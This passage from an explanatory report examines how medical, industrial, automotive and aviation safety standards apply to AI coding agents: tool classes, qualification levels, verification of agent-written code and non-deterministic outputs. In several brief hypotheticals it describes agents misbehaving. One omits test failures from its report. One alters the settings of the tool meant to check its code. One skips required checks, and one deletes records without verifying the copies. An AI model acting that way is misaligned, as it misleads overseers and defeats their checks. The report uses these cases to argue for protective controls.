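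The draft replaces the three classes with two levels of process rigour. Level I corresponds roughly to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. According to Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, a company could claim Level I if its software is very unlikely to contribute to harm, or if the harm would be negligible. Christian Kaestner is one of about 70 experts on the project.

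Because Level II combines classes B and C, software now in class B could face requirements that currently apply only to class C, such as the duty to plan development tools. But members of the German standards committee are discussing whether companies could keep something like classes B and C within Level II, so the effect is hard to predict.

Some of the smaller changes could matter more for agents. Kaestner and Furlong list static code review, which examines code without running it, as a new requirement for Level II. At both levels, companies would have to document their verification methods and the level of independence, presumably between whoever writes the software and whoever verifies it. A company whose agent checks its own work would then have to state this in its documentation.

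The draft also clarifies which supporting items a company must control. In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Kaestner describes these as whatever the company needs to recreate the software, such as a compiler. A company can recreate software from saved source code without its coding agent, so it could argue that the requirement does not cover the agent. That would be a step backwards, and the drafters could prevent it by adding a sentence about tools that write code.

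The committee revising IEC 62304 may not want to add a requirement for AI coding agents. Jama Software describes the small role of AI in the new edition as deliberate. The 2025 draft included requirements for AI planning, and NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes them as applying to devices that incorporate AI. By July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, the working draft had moved the AI material to an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. Separate AI standards are under development, which may explain the decision.

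Even the earlier requirements would have done little to control coding agents, because they concerned AI inside the product. A pump's software can contain thousands of lines written by an agent without including any AI. Companies that want rules for agents will have to write their own, and they have no good reason to wait until 2029.

### Code that nobody has read

Agents can write code faster than people can read it. In *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that develops medical software and prepares FDA submissions, calls code that no person has read "dark code". Innolitics argues that no code is compliant in itself, whoever wrote it, and that compliance depends on the evidence about the code. It disagrees with the many regulatory consultants who, it reports, think an AI-generated codebase can never obtain FDA clearance.

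This is commercial advice, not the position of the FDA or any other regulator. Innolitics sells the service it recommends and offers guaranteed clearance for some devices.

Its main example is a hypothetical group of cardiologists who have used AI to write a program that detects early heart failure from a wearable monitor. Innolitics would keep the program's core and do the following:

1. Treat the program as a black box and specify its inputs, outputs and required performance.
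2. Analyse the hazards, such as corrupted data or a false positive, and define controls for them.
3. Build a wrapper, a layer of conventional code that rejects bad inputs, handles crashes and checks that outputs are within expected limits.
4. List all third-party packages and replace insecure or outdated ones.
5. Test the program and wrapper together, and link every requirement to a risk control and a passing test.

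The wrapper is a good idea for any code that a company doesn't fully trust, but it misses wrong outputs that are still valid. If the program misses a patient's heart failure, "no sign of disease" is still a valid output. If an infusion pump delivers 5 ml an hour instead of 2 ml, the wrapper won't catch the error when both rates are within the pump's limits. Only the tests in the last step could catch these errors, and only if somebody thought of the right cases.

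Innolitics also points out that the FDA has accepted other practices that consultants once doubted, such as developing software in short cycles and selling programs without a graphical interface. These precedents show that the agency does not insist on one way of working. But Innolitics does not say that any of the cleared devices it names contains AI-written code, let alone code that nobody had read.

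Innolitics' own working rules are stricter than the black-box example suggests. When its engineers build software with agents, generated code must pass the tests, and someone must review the changes against the acceptance criteria and sign them off, before the company considers the code finished. Code is no longer dark once it has been properly reviewed in this way.

How far unread code can satisfy IEC 62304 depends on its safety class. Class A requires no unit verification, so a company could probably rely on testing the whole system. In class B the company has to verify each unit, but automated tests may be enough if its acceptance criteria allow this. Class C is much harder, because the company also needs a verified detailed design for every unit. It could have an agent write the design documents from the finished code, but they would describe what the code does, including its mistakes,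 rather than what it should do.

A company should therefore have a competent person read all agent-written class C code, and any class B code that helps to control a risk. The standard does not expressly require this, but tests alone are poor protection against a fault that nobody anticipated. Setting maximum lengths for functions and modules before the agent starts, as Innolitics recommends, helps make this reading feasible, since an engineer can properly check a change of 40 lines but will probably skim one of 4,000.

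## Grading a tool by the harm its errors could do: industrial and automotive rules

IEC 62304 lets each company decide how much evidence it needs about a tool. The industrial control and automotive standards are more specific because they grade a tool by what its errors could do to the product.

LDRA's *Test tool qualification for functional safety* describes the aim of tool qualification as an acceptably low risk from tool errors, either because the tool makes few errors or because those errors cannot affect safety. The maker of a mature compiler can make a good case that the compiler makes few errors. This is much harder to show for a coding agent because its error rate depends on the task, so a company using one will usually have to stop the errors from reaching the product.

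### The tool classes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 applies to electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as a controller that closes a boiler's fuel valve when the pressure gets too high. Several industries have their own versions, including IEC 61511 for process plants. A company gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, which sets how dependable the function must be. For example, a SIL 3 function that rarely has to act must fail less than once, on average, in every 1,000 times it is needed.

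Engineers can estimate how often a valve or sensor will fail, but they have no comparable way to calculate the chance that a programmer or tool has made a mistake. The standard therefore requires more rigorous development methods at higher levels and requires companies to control their tools.

The second edition, published in 2010, is still in force. It sorts off-line support tools, which cannot directly influence the safety-related system while it runs, into three classes. The 61508 Association, an industry group, explains them in its guidance for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*:

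| Class | What the tool does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Produces nothing that can contribute to the system's executable code or data, even indirectly | A text editor; a design tool that doesn't generate code |
| T2 | Helps to test or verify the design or code, so its errors can leave a defect unnoticed but cannot directly create one | A static analysis tool; a program that measures test coverage |
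| T3 | Produces output that can contribute to the executable code, directly or indirectly | An optimising compiler |

These classes apply to an agent only if it has no route to the live controller. Otherwise it is an on-line support tool, which the standard treats as part of the safety-related system.

An agent that edits source code is in T3 because it decides what the code will be. Even though an engineer can read everything it writes, it is not equivalent to a text editor, which only records what the engineer types.

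The association considers a compiler more critical than a program that generates source code, presumably because source code is much easier for people to read than compiled code. For the same reason, an agent's errors should be easier to find than a compiler's, but only if someone reads the code.

### One session, three classes

Suppose the boiler controller sometimes closes the valve because of electrical noise in the pressure readings, and an engineer asks an agent to fix this. The agent might do the following:

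1. It reads the code and drafts a note for the engineer on how the program filters the readings. This is T1 work if the note is only for information.
2. It runs the tests and reports the results. This is T2 work, because a defect could go unnoticed if the agent skips a test or leaves a failure out of its report.
3. It edits the filter. This is T3 work, because a mistake goes into the controller. If the new filter averages the readings over too long a period, the valve will close late.

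All this might take five minutes, and nobody decides when the agent moves from one class to the next. As with the FDA's risk classes, the company should classify the agent by its permissions and treat it as T3 if it can write to the source code. A company that wants a T1 agent to explain code can set up a separate configuration with read-only access.

Even an agent that only drafts text can belong above T1. Suppose the boiler's pressure limit is 10 bar and the agent writes 12 bar in the requirements. A programmer may then follow the requirements correctly and implement the wrong limit. Tools for managing requirements are usually in T1, but they store and link text that people have written. An agent that writes the requirements contributes indirectly to the executable code, so T3 fits it better.

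The choice matters because the standard requires no qualification, risk analysis or mitigation for a T1 tool, even if its errors could affect safety. EL-Sayed (2024) points this out in *IEC 61508*, a set of slides from the testing company UL Solutions.

### The evidence for each class

The company has to justify its choice of tools in every class. For T2 and T3, it also needs documentation that defines how the tool behaves and any limits on its use. It has to assess how much it relies on the tool and how the tool could fail, then address those failures. The 61508 Association suggests avoiding known bugs, restricting which functions people use, checking the outputs, or using a different tool for the same purpose.

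For T3 tools, the company also needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. This can come from a history of successful use in similar work, validation tests, or both. The validation record has to identify the version of the tool and its manual, the functions tested, the test cases and the results, with reasons for any failures.

This T3 requirement will be hard for an agent to meet. A programming language's definition determines what a compiler must do with each line of code, so a tester can tell whether the compiler got it right. An agent's manual explains its settings and permissions, but no manual can specify which code the agent should write when an engineer asks it to make a trip less sensitive to noise. The company can test whether the harness blocks writes outside the project folder, as the manual says it does, but it has no such specification against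 which to test the model's code.

If a company lacks evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification, the standard instead requires effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause in the safety-related system. For an agent, this is the more realistic way to comply, and it depends on the checks the company applies to the agent's work.

A certificate from an independent body could also help. Siemens' *Leveraging ISO 26262 tool certification in IEC 61508* says that tools for every development phase would ideally be certified, but the 61508 Association says certified programming tools are rare.

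The company also has to record which version and settings of a T2 or T3 tool it used for each item, and qualify every new version. It may reuse evidence from an earlier version if the new one is unlikely to contain new faults. The association warns that companies cannot assume this for complex tools such as compilers, and they have even less reason to assume it when an AI provider replaces a model.

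One of the association's criteria could do harm if a company applied it to agents without thinking. Assessors look for tools that pass their output automatically to the next tool, because people make mistakes when they transfer it by hand. An agent that can edit, compile, test and edit again unattended avoids those mistakes, but it also removes chances for an engineer to notice a problem. Not letting the agent approve its own pull requests restores one of those chances.

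### The draft third edition

EL-Sayed also criticises the second edition for not making the qualification requirements for T2 and T3 tools proportional to the SIL. The third edition addresses this in a new Annex H. A company first determines three things about its use of a tool:

- **Tool impact class (TIC).** TIC3 is for tools that automatically generate or transform something and can introduce errors into a safety function. TIC2 is for tools that look for errors and can miss them. TIC1 is for tools whose errors have a negligible impact compared with human errors, and these need no qualification.
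- **Functional safety impact (FSI).** This runs from 1 to 4, in line with the SIL of the safety function.
- **Error detection (TD).** TD1 means that checks on the tool's direct input or output catch its errors. TD2 means that checks on something derived from them do so. TD3 applies if the company has neither kind of check.

These determine the required confidence level, which the draft calls TUS and which also runs from 1 to 4. EL-Sayed's slides give these minimum levels, with a dash where there is no minimum:

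| TIC | FSI | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The slides date from November 2024, and the committee draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), came out in February 2025. Annex H is normative in that draft, so it would be binding on companies that claim compliance. A table in the draft balances the same four quantities, but the values in the slides may not be final.

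Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* still lists Annex H among the changes in the new edition. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, but the IEC has not yet published the edition. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A company can already use the method for planning, but it should check the values once the edition is out.

#### A worked case

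Suppose the boiler's pressure trip is a SIL 3 function and the agent edits its filter. The agent generates code, so it is in TIC3, and the FSI is 3. The required level then depends on how the company would catch a mistake:

- If an engineer and a static analysis tool check the edited source code and catch the agent's errors, TD1 applies and the agent needs TUS 1.
- If the company relies on tests of the compiled program, which is derived from the agent's output, TD2 applies and the agent needs TUS 2.
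- If the company has no means of detecting the errors, TD3 applies and the agent needs TUS 3.

The draft recommends much more work at TUS 3 than at TUS 1. According to EL-Sayed's slides, it highly recommends only two items at TUS 1, documentation for the tool's users and a plan that classifies the tool's use. A company could produce both for an agent in a few days. At TUS 2, the company should also assess the tool where it will be used, put it under configuration management, track its problems and collect evidence from its past use. At TUS 3, the draft also highly recommends evidence that the tool's developer specified and verified it. An AI provider might supply this evidence for a harness, but not for a model.

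A company should therefore aim for TD1 for a SIL 3 function. To claim TD1, the company has to check everything the agent changed, including compiler flags, unless only the source file leaves the agent's sandbox. Under the association's guidance for the current edition, any change in optimisation level is a significant modification of the safety-related software.

The table also covers an agent that only runs tests, which would be in TIC2. For the same pressure trip, it would need TUS 1 if an engineer compared its report with the original test logs and so caught any omissions, and TUS 2 without any such check.

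### Tool confidence levels in ISO 26262

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. Part 8, clause 11 covers confidence in software tools. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that a company treats the tool as a black box and determines its impact separately for each use.

The tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related product nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. The company then judges how confident it is that it would prevent or detect the tool's errors. TD1 means high confidence, TD2 medium confidence, and TD3 anything less. (Annex H uses the same abbreviations, but there they describe where the company detects an error.) The two judgements give the tool confidence level (TCL):

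| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is confusing because the highest level, TCL3, is for the tools that warrant the least confidence. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 must be qualified, unlike those at TCL1, and the choice of methods depends on both the level and how critical the product's safety function is.

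Almost any useful coding agent will be in TI2. *What Is a Software Tool?*, from Validas, which sells tool qualification, notes that even tools that reformat or restructure code might hide errors. An agent that only tidies a file for a braking system can therefore have a safety impact, so its confidence level depends on error detection.

*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) warns that several tools for building and testing neural networks, such as a car's lane detector, could end up at TCL2 or TCL3 because other means are unlikely to catch their errors. A mistake by one of these tools may make the network slightly worse, and nobody can find the fault by reading millions of numerical weights. Mistakes in ordinary C code written by an agent are easier to find, because engineers can read the code and conventional tools can analyse it. Such an agent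 could be rated TCL1, but the company would have to show that its checks work.

It would also have to show that the checks always happen. *Generation and Verification* (2026) describes an AI assistant for automotive software with a separate verification tool that the developer can start directly, and argues that a check is unreliable if the agent can skip it. This is correct, but developers can skip checks too, so it is safer to have the code repository run the checks on every proposed change and refuse any change that fails.

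The two schemes differ slightly when the company reliably catches the agent's errors. ISO 26262 requires no qualification in that case, however critical the function, while Annex H still requires TUS 1 for SIL 3 and SIL 4 functions. The stricter rule seems sensible for agents, because a plan that sets out what the agent may do takes little effort to write and gives the checks a definite scope.

### Could an agent pass qualification?

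If a company cannot justify TCL1, it has to qualify the agent. The company is responsible for the qualification even if the supplier provides a kit of documents and test reports. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) adds that a qualification holds only for a specific application. A supplier therefore cannot sell an agent as qualified for every use.

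ISO 26262 offers four methods, and for the most critical functions it favours the last two.

**Increased confidence from use** requires the company to show that the tool has worked well before, for the same purpose and in similar conditions. This is hard to show for coding agents, even though millions of people use them, because little of that use resembles work on braking software, few users record every malfunction, and providers often replace their models.

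The amount of use needed is also large. EL-Sayed's slides calculate it for software that runs inside a safety system. If the software fails at random, on average once every *a* hours, the probability of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − e<sup>−t/a</sup>. Setting this to 95% gives *t* ≈ 3*a*. For SIL 1, the slides set *a* to a million hours, so the company needs three million hours of use without a failure. That is about 340 years for one copy running continuously, or four months for a thousand copies.

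The same arithmetic applies to an agent's edits. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 edit in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a company would need about 30,000 edits in a row without one. The same version of the agent would have to make all of them on similar work, and someone would have to check each one well enough to know it was safe. A company that can check 30,000 edits that thoroughly probably has a good case for TCL1 anyway.

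In an **evaluation of the development process**, the company assesses how the supplier developed the tool. This could work for the harness if the supplier shares its records. It is much less informative for the model, because even an excellent process for collecting data, training and testing doesn't show an assessor whether the model can write a correct filter for a pressure sensor.

**Validation.** The company tests the tool against requirements for its intended use and examines how it malfunctions. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* applied this method to an existing verification tool, using a set of tests because the relevant use was detecting violations. *Tool Management Work Products*, from the open-source automotive software project Eclipse S-CORE, requires validation for any tool that needs qualification.

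An agent with a narrow job could pass in the same way. For example, a company could use an agent to look for breaches of MISRA C, a set of coding rules for critical software, and test the agent on several hundred files with known breaches. The company would have to set an acceptable miss rate in advance and repeat the tests. Validation does not work for a general-purpose agent, for the same reason as under the medical device rules.

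**Development to a safety standard.** The supplier develops the tool itself in compliance with a standard such as ISO 26262. A supplier could build a harness this way, at considerable cost, but current language models cannot comply. Under such standards, developers must trace each requirement to a piece of the design and test that piece, and a language model has no separate piece that handles, say, integer overflow. Better documentation from model providers would not change that.

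Validation for a narrow use is therefore the only method a whole agent could realistically pass today. For general code editing, a company is better off spending the money on checks that justify TCL1.

### AI as a development tool in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Neither IEC 61508's tool classes nor ISO 26262's confidence levels depend on whether a tool contains AI. The third edition of IEC 61508 will add little, because the committee draft only refers to external guidance on AI. The main guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists three situations that the report covers: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps to design and develop safety functions.

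The report sorts uses of AI into six levels. At A1 and A2, AI is part of the safety-related system, but only A1 allows it to make decisions automatically. Levels B1 and B2 are for AI that a company uses only during development, for instance as an off-line support tool. B1 applies if the function developed with it can make automated decisions, and B2 if it cannot. At level C, AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, AI has no effect on the safety function because the company has separated it sufficiently and controls its behaviour.

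An agent that writes code for the boiler's pressure trip would be at level B1, because the trip closes the valve without human approval. If the agent works only on the screen that shows operators the pressure history, level D may be possible. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) makes a similar argument for an AI system that shows operators how leaking hydrogen might spread, claiming level D because an independent, conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. Level C is arguably more accurate, because operators who trust a wrong prediction might make the situation worse before the shutdown system acts. The same doubt applies to the boiler screen, and a company that claims level D for the agent would also have to keep the agent out of the trip's source code.

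The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards fully cover the development and review of class I technology, partly cover class II, and do not cover class III. The language model in a coding agent is clearly not in class I, but whether it belongs in class II or III is debatable. The harness around the model is conventional software, so existing standards cover it.

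The report compares the risk of each combination of class and usage level, but only qualitatively. It does not specify how many tests a company should run on a B1 tool or what evidence to keep. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical national edition, has no clause devoted to development tools. However, its list of verification problems includes the main obstacles to qualifying an agent as a T3 tool: the lack of a specification written in advance, limited test coverage and unpredictable behaviour.

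ISO and the IEC are now turning the report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* says the first part will cover AI that companies use to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. The scope of TR 5469 does not include the word "verify", and adding it would bring in agents that run tests or review code. Companies are to use the specification alongside the existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace the tool classes in IEC 61508.

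TS 22440 was still under development in October 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

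## When checked output removes the need to qualify the tool: aviation

Under ISO 26262, a carmaker that is highly confident of catching a tool's errors does not have to qualify the tool. Aviation has a similar rule, but it depends on whether the company verifies the tool's output, which is easier to establish.

The rule is in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, which the US organisation RTCA published in 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text as ED-12C. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to show that airborne software complies with the law. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lets companies propose another way, but those that choose DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

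A company's duties under DO-178C depend on how badly a failure of the software could affect the aircraft. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure is level A, a hazardous one level B, a major one level C and a minor one level D. A program that limits how far an airliner's rudder can move at high speed would be level A, because too much movement could tear off the tail fin.

### The verified-output rule

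According to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a company that uses a tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C requires must qualify the tool unless it verifies the tool's output. If the output becomes part of the airborne software, the verification has to be independent of the tool. The forum is a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, and its papers are not official policy.

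IEC 61508 puts compilers in T3, its most demanding class of off-line tool, but typical aviation projects use a compiler without qualifying it because they test the compiled program anyway.

By the same reasoning, an unqualified agent may draft the code for the rudder limiter. The company then has to check the source code without relying on the agent. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, summarises what these checks have to establish:

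- The code does what the low-level requirements specify and contains no undocumented functions. (Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to code from directly.)
- It fits the software architecture.
- It is written so that someone can verify it.
- It follows the coding standard.
- Every low-level requirement traces to some code.
- It is accurate and consistent, which includes its longest running time, its memory use and its arithmetic.

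The company can use a mixture of human reviews, analyses and other tools for this. It also has to test the compiled program.

An agent can easily fail the first check by adding useful code, such as a fallback that keeps using the last airspeed reading when a sensor fails. Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code without a requirement behind it is a certification finding even if it works correctly. The company would have to remove the fallback, or write a requirement for it and assess whether an old airspeed reading is safe to use.

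The agent therefore saves time on writing code but not on checking it. Pothon points out that a company may be able to test less if it qualifies a code generator, but not if it only verifies the output of an unqualified one. Checking is probably most of the work on level A software, so the overall saving may be modest.

### Effects that are not part of the output

The rule suits tools whose only effect is the output they produce. Pothon lists several code generator errors that cannot affect safety. If a generator crashes, it normally produces no file, and if it produces invalid code, the compiler rejects it. But an agent that crashes halfway through a task may leave some files changed and others not, and the result may still compile. An agent could also change the settings of the analysis tool meant to check its code.

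DO-330, the companion standard on tool qualification, requires that when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one, the company prevent the unqualified tool from interfering with the check. The standard calls this protection. For an agent, this means running the official checks on a machine the agent cannot write to, with settings it cannot change.

A company that used a second agent to check the first would still have to qualify the second agent as a verification tool. The two would also need to be unlikely to make the same mistake. Pothon doubts that two conventional tools are different enough if they share a library. Two agents built on the same model share far more than a library, and agents built on different models may have learned the same faulty patterns from the same public code. The forum could not reach a consensus on how far using two different tools reduces the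 need for qualification, so Pothon's paper is a personal view.

### Tool qualification levels

If the company does not verify the output, it has to qualify the tool at one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs). TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the criticality of the software and on which of three criteria describes the use of the tool:

| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
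|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: its output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: it could miss an error, and the company uses its results to justify dropping or reducing some other process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: it could miss an error, but the company drops nothing else because of it | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

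An agent that writes flight code meets criterion 1. For the rudder limiter it would need TQL-1, unless the company verifies the code.

An agent that writes tests normally meets criterion 3, because the tests do not go into the aircraft but a bad one could miss an error. The company can avoid qualifying the agent by having someone review every test. Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, gives an example of what a reviewer should look for. An engineer asks a language model to write a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test calls the function and compares the result with an "expected" value that it gets by calling the same function again. It looks like a normal test but will pass whatever the function does.

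An agent that reviews code also meets criterion 3 if the company uses it only for the review. Criterion 2 applies if the company drops another check because of the agent's review. For example, it might stop testing the rudder limiter with out-of-range inputs because the agent found no problems in how the code handles them. DO-178C relies on several layers of checks to catch errors, and this would remove one. At levels A and B, the agent would then need TQL-4 instead of TQL-5.

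A company cannot easily avoid qualifying a reviewing agent by checking its output. The forum's paper requires the company to confirm the activity that the tool replaces, not just the results. If the agent reports five problems, an engineer can quickly confirm all five, but only a full review will show whether it missed a sixth. An unqualified agent is therefore useful as an extra reviewer but cannot replace a required review.

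One agent may do all three jobs in a session. DO-330 allows a company to qualify a tool's functions at different levels only if it can show that the less trusted functions do not affect the others. The company cannot show this when one model does all three jobs in the same conversation, so the strictest level would apply to the whole agent.

### What DO-330 requires

DO-330 has 76 objectives for a TQL-1 tool but only 14 for a TQL-5 tool. At TQL-5 the company treats the tool as a black box and needs no evidence of how the developer built it. Drawing on Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, the main steps at TQL-5 are:

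1. Write tool operational requirements, which state what the project needs the tool to do.
2. Install the tool where the project will use it, and test it there against those requirements.
3. Confirm that the requirements cover everything the company wants to rely on the tool for, and that the tool meets the project's needs in practice.
4. Analyse the tool's known problems to see whether they limit what the company can rely on it for.
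5. Keep the tool and its records under configuration management and quality assurance.

From TQL-4 upwards, the company also needs life-cycle data from the tool's developer, such as plans, requirements and test results. This data must describe every function of the tool, including those the company does not intend to use. Pothon compares the effort of qualifying a code generator under criterion 1 to that of developing the airborne software itself.

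Vendors of conventional tools often do much of the qualification work. MathWorks' *DO Qualification Kit (for DO-178 and DO-254)*, for example, contains qualification plans, operational requirements and test cases for specific versions of the company's verification tools. The user still has to adapt them to the project, because a qualification covers only one airborne system.

### Where a general-purpose language model falls short

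The biggest gap, as for a T3 tool under IEC 61508, is that there is no complete statement of what the model is supposed to do. The requirements for a qualified code generator contain every rule for translating a diagram into source code, but nobody can write such rules for turning an engineer's requests into code. From TQL-4 upwards, the company would also have to describe all of the model's functions, including the many that have nothing to do with aircraft software.

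TQL-5 looks more promising because the operational requirements only have to cover the functions the company uses. A company might require an agent to report every place where a program requests extra memory while running, which coding standards for critical software often forbid. One miss in testing would show that the agent fails this requirement. The company could lower the requirement to 99% of cases, but then somebody would still have to look for the other 1%. A conventional analysis tool can find every case, so there is little reason to use an agent. This problem is likely to be common, since conventional tools already tend to do well at the jobs that people can specify completely.

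Repeating the tests would not necessarily give the same results either, and DO-178C's predecessor allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools.

The life-cycle data is also missing. DO-330 allows a company to fill gaps in the data for a commercial tool, but a language model has no traceable design to document.

Problem reports are less useful for AI models for the same reason. A compiler vendor can warn that one version miscalculates a particular operation, and the company can then ban that operation. An AI provider may know that its model sometimes fails to follow instructions, but it can't list the requests that will cause this.

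New versions cause the same difficulty as under IEC 61508. When a tool changes, DO-330 requires the company to analyse the impact and repeat the affected checks. A new model would require repeating all the checks, because nobody can say which behaviour has stayed the same.

### NASA's trial qualifications

NASA has investigated how to qualify formal-methods tools, which prove mathematically that a program or design has certain properties. One type, the model checker, determines whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state. That question has a definite right answer, so a model checker is much easier to specify than a coding agent.

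Companies had rarely qualified such tools, so NASA, with the FAA's encouragement, paid for two studies between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the one led by Kestrel Technology. Seven researchers from three organisations simulated the qualification of two sets of tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. The project took two years, but this is only a rough guide to the effort qualification takes, because the team also studied the theory behind the tools and the risks of using several in a chain. It still suggests that qualifying a tool is a substantial project, even when the tool has a precise specification.

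Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa carried out the other study, on a model checker called Kind 2. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues (2017) report two approaches in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*. In one, they produced a qualification package for Kind 2 itself. In the other, they had Kind 2 generate a proof certificate, a proof of its answer that a separate program can check. A company could then qualify the proof checker instead of Kind 2.

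The proof-checking approach is more promising for coding agents because the company would not need to specify how the agent works. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a language model generates the software and conventional formal tools outside the model verify it. The paper acknowledges that certification would also require tool qualification, independence, configuration management and evidence about the development process.

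Such a checker cannot replace all human review. In Pothon's experience, automatic checking of an unqualified generator's output has worked for configuration files and databases, where engineers can define the correct content precisely. For more complex source code, companies need manual reviews as well. A proof also covers only the stated properties. If the requirement for the rudder limiter gives the wrong maximum angle, the agent can write code that provably enforces the wrong angle.

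### Tracking what the agent wrote

Peter Seres works for Astra Labs, a European company that develops assurance software for space and aviation projects. The slides cited above, from September 2025, describe DO-330 qualification as "currently not feasible for LLMs" (large language models). Models have become much more capable since then, but they still have no complete specification or traceable design.

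Seres proposes using models as unqualified tools and making sure the necessary checks happen. The project would label everything AI generates, including requirements, code, tests, documents and analyses, and record whether someone has reviewed it. Its assurance plan would describe how the team uses AI. Seres also recommends using models trained for specific tasks, verifying them for each use, and giving them only selected and checked project data.

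The labelling addresses a weakness in the verified-output rule, which protects the aircraft only if people know which outputs need verifying. If an engineer copies an agent's unlabelled draft requirement into the project database, a colleague may later assume that someone derived it from the aircraft's system requirements, and write code and tests to match. A label would show the colleague that nobody had reviewed it.

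However, a label can't show how carefully someone did the review. A company should also record the reviewer's name and findings, and have the harness apply the labels so that engineers don't have to remember to. Astra Labs has a commercial interest because it offers a product for this kind of tracking. It claims in its slides that the benefits offset the cost of the extra reviews, but gives no figures.

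### Recent positions of the FAA, EASA and NASA

The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance suggests that AI could generate some of the documents that support certification. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center quote this passage as part of the "buzz" about AI in certification and set out to find whether any science supports it. According to Parasoft, which sells software testing tools, their report cautioned against using language models to draft safety evidence. Parasoft itself is more favourable, provided that the models can draw only on verifiable sources.

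Until NASA's policy develops further, its Software Engineering Handbook recommends that projects limit AI to applications that are not safety-critical, unless they have a documented AI safety case. The recommendation is mainly about AI in NASA's software systems and decision-making, so it is unclear whether it covers an agent that drafts code for engineers to verify.

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance on trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. EUROCAE is preparing a standard for AI in aviation, ED-324, which it aimed to complete in December 2026. Zietsman describes ED-324 as replacing some of DO-178C's central ideas for AI systems, for example by tracing data and models instead of code. That makes sense for a neural network on board an aircraft. But if an agent writes ordinary C code for the rudder limiter, the aircraft has no AI on board, and engineers can still trace and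 test the code under DO-178C.

A company that wants to use an agent should therefore describe it in the plan for software aspects of certification, the document in which the company tells the authority how it will comply with DO-178C. The plan should state which tasks the agent will do, which checks will cover its output and why the company believes the agent needs no qualification. If the authority disagrees, the company will want to know before the agent has written much of the code.

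## Outputs that vary between runs and between model versions

DO-178B, the aviation standard that DO-178C replaced, allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output for the same input under the same conditions. A coding agent is normally non-deterministic. For example, a vaccine plant might ask an agent to move each month's freezer temperature records to an archive. In May the agent might copy the files, compare the copies with the originals and then delete the originals. In June, given the same request, it might delete the originals without comparing them, leaving a damaged copy as the only record of whether a batch stayed cold.

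### Four causes of variation

Much of the variation comes from random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) gives this as the reason the same question can get two different answers. If the model gives 90% to the token that begins the comparison and 10% to the token that begins the deletion, the agent will skip the comparison in about one run in ten.

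Rare differences add up over a long session. If each of 200 steps has a 0.1% chance of differing between runs, about 18% of sessions will differ in at least one step, because 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.18. Engineers can turn sampling off by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable token, but not every provider allows this.

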